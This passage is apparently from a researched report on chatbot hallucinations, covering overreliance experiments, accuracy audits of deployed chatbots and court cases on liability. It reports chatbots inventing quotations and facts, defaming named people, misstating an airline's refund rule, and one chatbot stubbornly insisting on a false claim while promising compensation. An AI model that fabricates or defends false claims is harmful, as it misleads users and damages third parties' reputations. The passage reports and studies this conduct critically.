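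Two other experiments in the review by Blanchard and colleagues had broadly similar results. In Spearing and colleagues (2025), a message about the unreliability of AI lowered general trust in AI as a source but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared three remedies with 400 participants, who solved logic problems from a law school entrance test and estimated numbers from images. The remedies were showing a permanent disclaimer, highlighting the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest, and removing the direct answer so that people had to work it out from the advice.

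All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, participants became more confident after a poor decision. If a disclaimer or extra step only makes people follow all advice less often, its benefit depends on how often the advice is wrong.

Highlighting could in principle do better, because it directs attention to particular words. Blanchard and colleagues list it among the cues that have changed behaviour. However, its usefulness depends on the detector, and even the best probes miss many fabricated details. A reader could easily assume that an unhighlighted detail is correct.

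Software can also prompt people to think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such prompts reduced overreliance on AI suggestions about nutrition, though the suggestions did not come from a modern chatbot. Making answers easy to check may not be enough. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and kept a search engine available next to it. Their 77 participants took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who relied most on the errors often copied whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task material first. Some hesitated over a false statement but still accepted it.

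### Training and expertise

Training seems more promising when it tells people where a particular system fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of an AI's typical errors in three kinds of task. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this helped people detect errors and better judge when to rely on the AI.

General training in AI does not fully protect people from a chatbot's errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT suggestions available to a randomly chosen group, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all the physicians had been trained, the trial cannot show whether the harm would have been greater without training.

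In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 111 novice medical students, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it.

The clearest comparison of experts with novices comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a smaller drop but still a large one. Radiologists can check a suggestion against the image, while someone reading a fabricated citation has no comparable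 evidence in front of them.

Confidence in one's own knowledge is less useful than experience for judging a model's answers. In the exam experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at this. Their AUROC for GPT-3.5's answers was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the other participants.

### Fewer errors and less checking

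The experiments differ from ordinary use in ways that could make overreliance look larger or smaller than it is. Most participants received a few dollars for a session of about 15 to 20 minutes, and a wrong answer did them no harm. Someone with a real symptom or a refund at stake might check more carefully. But 37–50% of the answers in the experiments by Steyvers and by the two Kim teams were wrong, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than a current chatbot normally would. The models were also older than current ones, and the 2024 experiment used answers generated in July 2023.

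A more accurate chatbot could make people check less, but none of these experiments varied the chatbot's accuracy and compared how often people checked. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and the readers then followed many of the wrong ones. This hints at such an effect, but every reader saw the same sequence, so the experiment cannot show how much the ten correct suggestions mattered.

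Even if people checked a more accurate chatbot less, they would probably accept fewer errors in total. In the 2025 experiment on sources, participants agreed with 77% of the wrong answers that came with an explanation and sources. At that rate, people would accept about 38 errors from a chatbot that got 50 out of 100 questions wrong. If it got only 10 wrong, they could accept at most 10 errors, even if they never checked anything. Cutting the error rate by more than about 23% would therefore always reduce the number of errors accepted.

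A similar calculation is possible for the 2024 experiment, in which people without AI answered 74.2% of the medical questions correctly. People who accepted every answer from a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time would get 90% right. These calculations assume that people keep asking the same questions. If a chatbot's good record leads them to use it for decisions about medicines or legal deadlines that they used to take to a professional, fewer errors could still do more harm.

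## Audits of answers from deployed chatbots

How many false answers people accept depends partly on how many their chatbots give them. Laboratory benchmarks usually test a model by itself, while an audit tests the finished product, including its search, hidden instructions and filters. Most audits have four steps:

1. The auditors choose questions that people really ask, for example from a broadcaster's audience or from search trends.
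2. They put the questions to public chatbots and save the answers with any links.
3. Specialists check each answer against the evidence and grade it on fixed criteria.
4. The auditors count how many answers have each kind of fault.

The consumer organisation Which? asked five free AI tools 15 questions about pensions, debt and other money matters. Its researchers marked each answer out of 20 on each of five criteria, including accuracy and clarity.

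### Two studies of news answers

In December 2024, the BBC collected answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC gave the chatbots access to its website and asked them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists who knew the subjects graded 362 answers. They found significant issues in 51% and at least some issues in 91%. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* adds that 19% of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors, such as wrong dates. Of the quotations the chatbots attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article.

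The BBC then ran a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of the same four chatbots. Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found a significant issue in 45% and some kind of issue in 81%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other three, mainly because of its poor sourcing.

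In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, a drop too large to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that change could easily be due to chance because the second round had only 237 answers. The comparison is also rough because the questions changed and the first round used paid versions of some chatbots.

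The EBU has apparently not repeated the study in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the previous year's figures.

### Inventions, poor sources and missing context

A "significant issue" need not be a false statement. The table shows the three most common kinds in the larger study.

| | Answers with a significant issue | Typical faults |
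|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | No source, or a source that does not support the claim |
| Accuracy | 20% | Wrong or outdated facts, altered or invented quotations |
| Context | 14% | Missing background or perspectives that a non-expert needs |

An answer can have several faults, so the figures add up to more than 45%. Only 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems, so the other 25% had a significant issue of a different kind. Reports of the studies often omit this distinction. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* states that chatbots misrepresent news content in 45% of cases, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, changes the BBC's "issues" to "errors".

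Many of the accuracy problems were not fabrications either. Some answers repeated information that had once been true. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

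The clearest fabrications were quotations. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed quotations to the Unite union and the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere. It also reworded a genuine quotation from Unite's general secretary. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. These problems affected about 126 answers, or 5% of all those graded, and included quotations that were altered or attributed to the wrong person. The 12% is a share of answers, so it is not directly comparable with the 13% in the first BBC study, which is a share of quotations.

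Therefore, neither 5% nor 20% is a fabrication rate. The study may also count some invented claims only as sourcing problems. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with the study lists hallucinated sources and wrong attributions as separate faults, but the headline figures combine them.

The rate of significant issues varied widely with the subject of the question. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, a figure that had changed repeatedly, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different mix of questions could therefore have changed the overall rate considerably.

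The graders also worked for organisations with an interest in the result. Public broadcasters want more control over how chatbots use their articles, and the study includes a call for it. The chatbots still invented quotations, but the graders' expectations could more easily have affected their judgements about "sufficient context".

### False stories already in circulation

The chatbots in the EBU study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits whether chatbots repeat false claims about the news. In its audits, the share of prompts that the chatbots declined fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of responses with false information rose from 18% to 35%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

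The rise is probably due in part to chatbots refusing less often, but the false share of the answers they gave also rose, from about 26% to 35%. The prompts they had previously declined may have been the harder ones. Chatbots had also begun to search the web, where they could find the false stories and repeat them without fabricating anything.

NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR ran a further test in July 2026, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots corrected that premise. Across all the questions, they debunked the false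 story about three quarters of the time.

NPR also entered the questions into four search engines. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the false story, and a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story at all. By these criteria, the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries at the top of some search pages failed more often.

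Both standards are lenient. To meet them, a search page needed only one sound link, which a user might never open, and a chatbot needed only one sign of doubt. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph of its answer. NPR classed such answers as muddled. Each chatbot answered only 30 questions, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is too large to rank chatbots with similar scores.

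NPR also cites a Washington University in St. Louis study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. About one in nine claims had no support in the cited sources. Only a small fraction of these were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations.

### Civic information in the United Kingdom

A single round of questions can miss an error that appears only on some days. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact therefore repeated its questions daily for ten weeks in its first benchmark, published in October 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Its staff graded the answers by hand on five criteria:

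- Factuality: the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
- Transparency: the answer cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- Timeliness: the information is current.
- Consistency: the answer stays materially the same over time and across wordings.
- Civic responsibility: the answer is balanced and does not amplify misinformation.

The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic questions. However, some presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Such an answer could cause someone to miss a benefit or a deadline, even though the rule in it is real. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

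Full Fact found many more serious errors in a separate trial that began in February 2026. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about viral claims just before publishing fact checks of them. In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. When asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT said the video matched footage of a fire in Tel Aviv and supplied a broadcaster, a date and a street name. The charity did not give an error rate, so the count cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

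The two results are compatible, because voter identification is an established subject with plenty of reliable material about it, while there may be none about a new viral video. Some models corrected their answers once they could find the published fact check. Others repeated the error, and Grok replaced a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, with the false claim that he was not the mayor.

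OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their programming interfaces (APIs), not the products most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Both objections are fair if the trial is treated as an audit of the consumer products. Google also said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the model could probably find the fact checks, so the retest does not show what users would have seen when the claims were new.

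### Medical recommendations

*First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026) measures how much harm a patient could suffer if a doctor followed an AI system's recommendations exactly. The researchers built 100 cases from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, changing details to protect the patients. They listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing a drug. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action for its case from 1 (should not be done) to 9 (essential).

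A system can err by recommending a harmful action (an error of commission) or by leaving out a necessary one (an error of omission). An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

The researchers tested 20 language models and four medical tools that search clinical sources. Depending on the system, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The medical tools generally did better than the general-purpose models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any of the systems.

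The severe-harm rates are not hallucination rates, because an answer can cause harm through an omission or a bad recommendation without inventing any facts. In one case, a patient with advanced cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of the drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended trying again with precautions. Gemini's recommendation was dangerous, but it did not depend on an invented fact. An incomplete plan can still mislead a doctor in much the same way as a fabrication, because it looks just like a complete one.

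The grading may exaggerate omissions. A language model compared each answer with the list of actions and often marked an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the missing actions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting. Even so, the model agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

The study differs from an audit of a public chatbot because the researchers reached most systems through APIs, supplied detailed clinical notes and, in some conditions, asked for complete recommendations. A patient using a free app might provide only half of those details. The researchers tested some clinical products by hand, but they warn that none of the rates measure how often harm occurs in practice.

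*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a test by Draelos and colleagues in which 5–13% of the answers to patients' questions were unsafe. The test used 222 questions and four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which newer models have since replaced.

### Rates from real conversations

Auditors choose their own questions, whereas a company can sample what its users actually ask. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with GPT-5, gives error rates for four models with web search:

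| | Incorrect claims ÷ all claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The figure for GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used in the EBU study, is close to the EBU's finding that each chatbot had significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of its answers. The agreement is partly luck, since the questions and graders were different, but it suggests that the journalists' accuracy grades were not extremely harsh.

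OpenAI's later figures are harder to interpret. AIgazine reports results from the company's document on GPT-5.2, based on prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims 0.8% of the time, and 5.8% of its answers had at least one major error. GPT-5 Thinking's figures on the same test were 1.1% and 7.3%, so the newer model's rate of incorrect claims was about a quarter lower. In the earlier chart, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of incorrect claims was 4.5%, about four times as high as in the newer test, yet its share of answers with a major error was about a third lower. The prompts or the grading must have changed, so comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with the earlier 4.5% would greatly overstate the progress.

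Some figures are only relative, so they can't be used to work out how often a model is wrong. According to Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. If the flagged answers came from the older model, the comparison also favours the newer one, because the questions were chosen for the older model's failures.

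### Why the percentages do not combine

The audits count different things and have different baselines:

| | Answers collected | Main result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, first study | December 2024 | 51% of answers had a significant issue | None |
| BBC/EBU | May–June 2025 | 45% of answers had a significant issue | None |
| NPR | July 2026 | About 75% of answers debunked a false story | Search engines |
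| Full Fact | 2026, over ten weeks | Mixed, on five criteria | None |
| *First, do NOHARM* | By 2026 | Potential for severe harm in 2.9–24.6% of cases | Doing nothing, and physicians |
| OpenAI | By 2025 | 4.8–22.0% of answers had a major incorrect claim | Older models |

An average of these percentages would have no meaning. The same answers can produce very different error rates depending on whether an audit counts wrong claims or answers that contain one. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers with ten claims each, and 20 of the 1,000 claims are wrong. The error rate per claim is 2%, but the rate per answer is 20% if the errors are spread over 20 answers and 5% if they are concentrated in five. Neither rate shows whether the errors were serious, and some audits used much harder questions than others.

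Audits also go out of date quickly. By the time the EBU study came out in October 2025, OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. In OpenAI's chart, one GPT-5 model gave roughly half as many answers with major errors as GPT-4o, and the other gave roughly a quarter as many. Repeating the same questions does not fully solve the problem, because companies can fix the specific failures that auditors report. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. A repeat of NPR's test would record this as an improvement, even if similar questions still produced false summaries. Auditors can guard against this by keeping some questions secret and adding new ones each time.

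A baseline is just as important, because people who do not use a chatbot get their information elsewhere. In the medical study, 101 physicians wrote plans for some of the same cases. They scored higher with GPT-5.4's help than with conventional resources, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. The news studies have no such comparison, so we cannot tell how often journalists' answers would have had "significant issues" on the same criteria. A future study could ask journalists to answer the same questions, then mix their unlabelled answers with the chatbots' before grading.

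## Court cases: individual harm and who is liable

Court records sometimes show how a chatbot's faulty answer affected people, because a claimant usually has to prove what the answer was, who believed it and what loss followed. Audits only count faulty answers. Courts have decided few such claims. In four of the best-known decisions, from Canada, China, the United States and Germany, the claimants won two and lost two.

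### Air Canada's refund policy

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its answer, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reduction after the journey. Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and C$845.38 to return, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

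The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ruled for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which requires the claimant to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed to another page on the site that gave the correct rule. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check one against the other. He awarded C$650.88 for the extra cost of the flights, and C$812.02 in total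 with interest and fees.

The ruling has limited weight as a precedent because, as Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. It also does not settle whether a contract could protect a company, since Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy. It is also unclear whether a language model invented the rule. The airline did not explain how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the answer may have come from a badly written script. Rivers's reasoning would apply to either kind of system.

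The customer with the coat would have a weaker claim than Moffatt. She asked about her gift after 40 days, when the real 30-day limit had already passed, so the invented exception caused her little harm beyond a wasted trip to the post office. If she had asked on day 20 and the chatbot's answer had led her to wait past day 30, she would have lost the refund.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

A Chinese student found that a court may award nothing for a false answer if the user cannot prove a loss. In 2025, he asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated that it was right. According to City News Service, it told him it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the error only after he produced official admissions documents. He followed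 the suggestion and sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim around the end of 2025, and neither side appealed. Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, sets out three findings:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company.
- The chatbot is a service, not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault.
- The company was not at fault, since it had warned users and taken measures against hallucination, and the student had shown no actual harm.

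To assess fault, the court compared the company with its competitors. In their summary of the case, Song and Wang explain that the company had used accuracy measures common in the industry. The judges also warned that strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

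Both chatbots offered money that their operators did not intend to pay, but Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own policy, and the customer spent more than C$1,600 on flights after reading it. The Chinese developer had no connection with the university, and the student could not show that he had lost anything by believing the campus existed. He would have had a better case if he had paid a deposit on a flat near the supposed campus, although he would still have had to show that the developer was careless.

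### The radio host and the lawsuit

False statements about people raise a different problem, because the person harmed is usually not the one using the chatbot. *Walters v. OpenAI* was apparently the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot had defamed someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who was on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious and established within 90 minutes that it was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

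In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI on several independent grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes the order at length. Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings and knew from experience that it could produce fiction. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact, and Riehl himself did not believe it. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

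Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability, under which a developer could be liable for any mistake no matter how careful it had been. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he offered none. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made great efforts to reduce hallucinations, and Walters did not challenge that evidence.

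Goldman considers the suit so weak that it offers limited guidance for later ones. The decision is of little help in cases where readers believe a false accusation and act on it. If an employer had rejected Walters for a job because of ChatGPT's answer, the questions of belief and damage would have been very different.

### Google's summary of two publishers

In Germany, a court in Munich took a stricter view of the AI Overviews in Google's search results. The claimants in LG München I (2026) were a publishing house and one of its companies. In January 2026, someone searched for the name of the house's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes", described the business as known for dubious practices, and linked it to unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about another business,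 which did not mention the publishers.

The publishers complained to Google on 2 February. A similar summary still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked them for more information.

Google argued that it had only displayed information from other websites. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because Google's system had chosen the wording and structure and, above all, because none of the linked pages contained the alleged connection. Google therefore could not use the protection EU law gives to companies that merely host other people's content.

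Google's lawyers added that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher can be liable for a false headline even if readers could find the truth inside the paper, and the overview likewise made a complete statement with no sign that it might be unreliable. The court also said the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

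German law let the court order Google to stop without finding it at fault. The judges suggested that a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained. For ordinary search results, German law limits that duty to obvious violations. The judges refused to apply the same limit to overviews because Google can compare its own summary with the linked pages. The limit would also have left the publishers without a remedy for less obvious falsehoods, since the linked websites had never made the statements.

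The court rejected two of the publishers' requests, one because they had not shown that the statement was false. It awarded no damages, although Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. The ruling is interim, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

Four days later, in a dispute over trademarks and unfair competition, a Berlin court took a different view of the same kind of product. It held that users understand AI summaries as information drawn from other websites, and that the search company only provides the technical framework. The law firm Grünecker, in its commentary *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), considers this view closer to how AI search works in practice. The court's description fits a summary that is faithful to its sources, but it fits the Munich overview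 poorly because the central accusation there appeared in none of the overview's sources.

### Cases still open in the United States

James Keene's case against Google may settle some of the questions that *Walters* left open. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated, citing Wikipedia, that he was serving a life sentence without parole, and later stated that the sentence was for murdering three women. According to the complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such statement.

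In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of the suit to proceed. Google had argued that AI Overviews were not statements of fact and carried a warning about mistakes, but the judge found that the parties still disputed whether the warning had appeared. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Google had not answered it by the next day, when Bot Mutiny reported the filing in *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

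The main difference from *Walters* is that Keene says he repeatedly told Google about the errors. He alleges that the company apologised privately in 2025, yet an overview in June 2026 again described him as in prison for life. As a limited public figure, he must prove actual malice, and ignoring a specific complaint is better evidence of malice than knowing that models hallucinate in general. Google could reply that it tried to fix the problem but the system generated a new version of the false claim. The court would then have to decide how thorough a correction must be when the same claim can return in different words.

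Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a similar suit against Google in Delaware. He alleges that its AI products, including the older chatbot Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. In July 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the case. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents her decision as a ruling on ordinary defamation law that leaves the new questions about AI for later.

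Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, an allegation he says came from the chatbot itself. The judge would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that an AI tool could examine its own programming. However, a chatbot's account of its training is weak evidence, because the model generates it like any other answer and can fabricate it.

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit in California by a Florida pastor who says that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice. He alleges that the advice led him to delay seeking care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He will probably have to show that the advice caused the delay and that earlier treatment would have helped.

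### What the decisions have in common

The four decided cases conflict less than their results suggest, because the claimants asked for different things.

| | Standard | Warnings and links | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Reasonable care | A link to the correct rule did not protect the airline | C$650.88 in extra fares |
| Hangzhou | Fault | Warnings helped the developer | None shown |
| *Walters* | Negligence, plus actual malice for a public figure | Warnings helped the developer | None claimed |
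| Munich | No fault needed for an order to stop | Links and users' general knowledge did not protect Google | Damage to business reputation, with no sum to prove |

The Munich court's no-fault rule applies to an order to stop publishing a statement. The other three claimants wanted money, and in all three cases it mattered how careful the company had been. A court could order a careful company to remove a false statement and, without contradicting itself, refuse to make the company pay for harm already done.

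None of the decisions treats the chatbot itself as responsible. The Hangzhou court held that a model cannot make a binding promise for its provider. Whether the provider is liable for false information is a separate question. Rivers held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's description of the refund rule but did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract.

Warnings have the strongest effect when the legal claim depends on what a particular reader believed. Riehl knew about hallucinations and distrusted the answer, so nobody in that case was misled. Warnings should count for less when the reader did believe the answer, particularly since a general disclaimer may do little to change how people use it. If a chatbot falsely calls someone a murderer, a warning shown to the reader protects that person only if it stops the reader from believing the accusation.

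The law also recognises some harms without proof of financial loss or physical injury. Keene is suing for defamation *per se*, a category of accusations so serious that the law can presume damage. He asks for at least $2.5 million in one part of his complaint and apparently $250 million in another.

### Strict liability or reasonable care

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost $B$ is lower than the expected loss it would prevent:

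$$B < P\,L ,$$

where $P$ is the reduction in the probability of harm and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose that a shop's chatbot answers a million questions a year and 5,000 of the answers are wrong, with an average loss of $50. A verifier that catches half of the errors would save customers $125,000. If it costs $60,000, a careful shop should install it.

The shop would also install it under strict liability, since $60,000 is less than $125,000. The two rules differ in who bears the $125,000 loss from the 2,500 errors that remain. Customers bear it under a standard of reasonable care, and the shop pays it under strict liability.

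The case for strict liability is that the company profits from the chatbot and can spread the cost of its errors over all its customers. It also has a reason to find precautions that a court would never think of. Outsiders have difficulty proving carelessness because they cannot see how a model was trained or tested, and Walters lost on negligence partly for lack of such evidence. Goldman points out that industry practice is also a weak standard for judging companies because OpenAI largely sets that practice itself. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, also wants American courts to hold companies accountable for the harm their chatbots do.

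The argument for a reasonable-care standard is that strict liability might suppress valuable answers. Suppose a right answer to a health question is worth $10 to the user, a wrong one costs the user $100, and the chatbot is right 99% of the time. On average, each time the question is asked, the user gains $9.90 from right answers and loses $1 from wrong ones. But if the company earns one cent per answer and strict liability makes it pay the full $1, it will refuse the question. It could charge more or buy insurance, but a free chatbot would probably abstain more often. The training experiments show that abstaining can also prevent many correct answers.

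A duty of care is also easier to apply to chatbots than the *Walters* decision might suggest, because researchers have measured the effects of several precautions. For example, an instruction not to guess sharply reduced invented values in the Earn an Honest Dollar test. A court could ask whether an operator used such an instruction, gave the model the relevant documents, tested the answers and corrected reported errors. Following industry practice should not be enough if nobody in the industry used an available measure that was cheap and effective.

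The argument about lost answers is much weaker for people like Keene, who get no benefit from other people's searches and cannot choose a more careful chatbot. It is also weak for a shop's own returns policy, since the shop knows the rule and can display fixed text. Strict liability therefore makes most sense for false accusations that continue after a complaint and for a company's statements about its own terms. For general questions, where nobody could check every answer in advance, a duty of reasonable mitigation seems better.

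### Rules on accuracy

No general law in the EU, the United States or China requires every chatbot answer to be true. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest for statements about people, because it requires personal data to be accurate and companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The Munich publishers could not use the GDPR because it protects only individual people.

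When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, along with correct details about his family and home town. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority, arguing that a small disclaimer does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. It asked the authority to order corrections and fine OpenAI. This kind of complaint does not require anyone to have believed the answer, whereas Walters's defamation claim first failed on that point.

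Two other EU laws are narrower. The AI Act will require an appropriate level of accuracy from "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but most ordinary chatbot conversations fall outside that category. The Munich court found that the Act let the publishers complain to a regulator but gave them no other claim of their own. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable without fault if a defect causes injury or damages property, but the directive does not cover a loss like Moffatt's or a damaged reputation. Courts will have to decide whether a false answer makes a chatbot defective.

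In the United States, the defamation suits rest on state law. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, for example by exaggerating a chatbot's accuracy. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for content that others provide. Whether it covers text that a company's own model generates remains disputed, and the Georgia court rejected Walters's claim without relying on it.

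China's Interim Measures for generative AI require providers to take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable. This duty to make an effort fits the Hangzhou court's approach. The lawyer Ivy Liang describes Chinese practice as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". She advises providers to keep records of their warnings, safeguards and responses to complaints, because a court will examine them.

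### Which errors reach a court

Court cases cannot show how often chatbots harm people. To bring a claim, someone must discover the false statement, keep a copy, identify the company and decide that suing is worth the trouble. Moffatt had a screenshot, a small sum at stake and access to a tribunal that charged C$125 in fees. Someone who misses a benefit deadline because of a wrong answer may never learn why. People whom a chatbot defames in a private conversation usually can't know about it unless a user like Riehl tells them.

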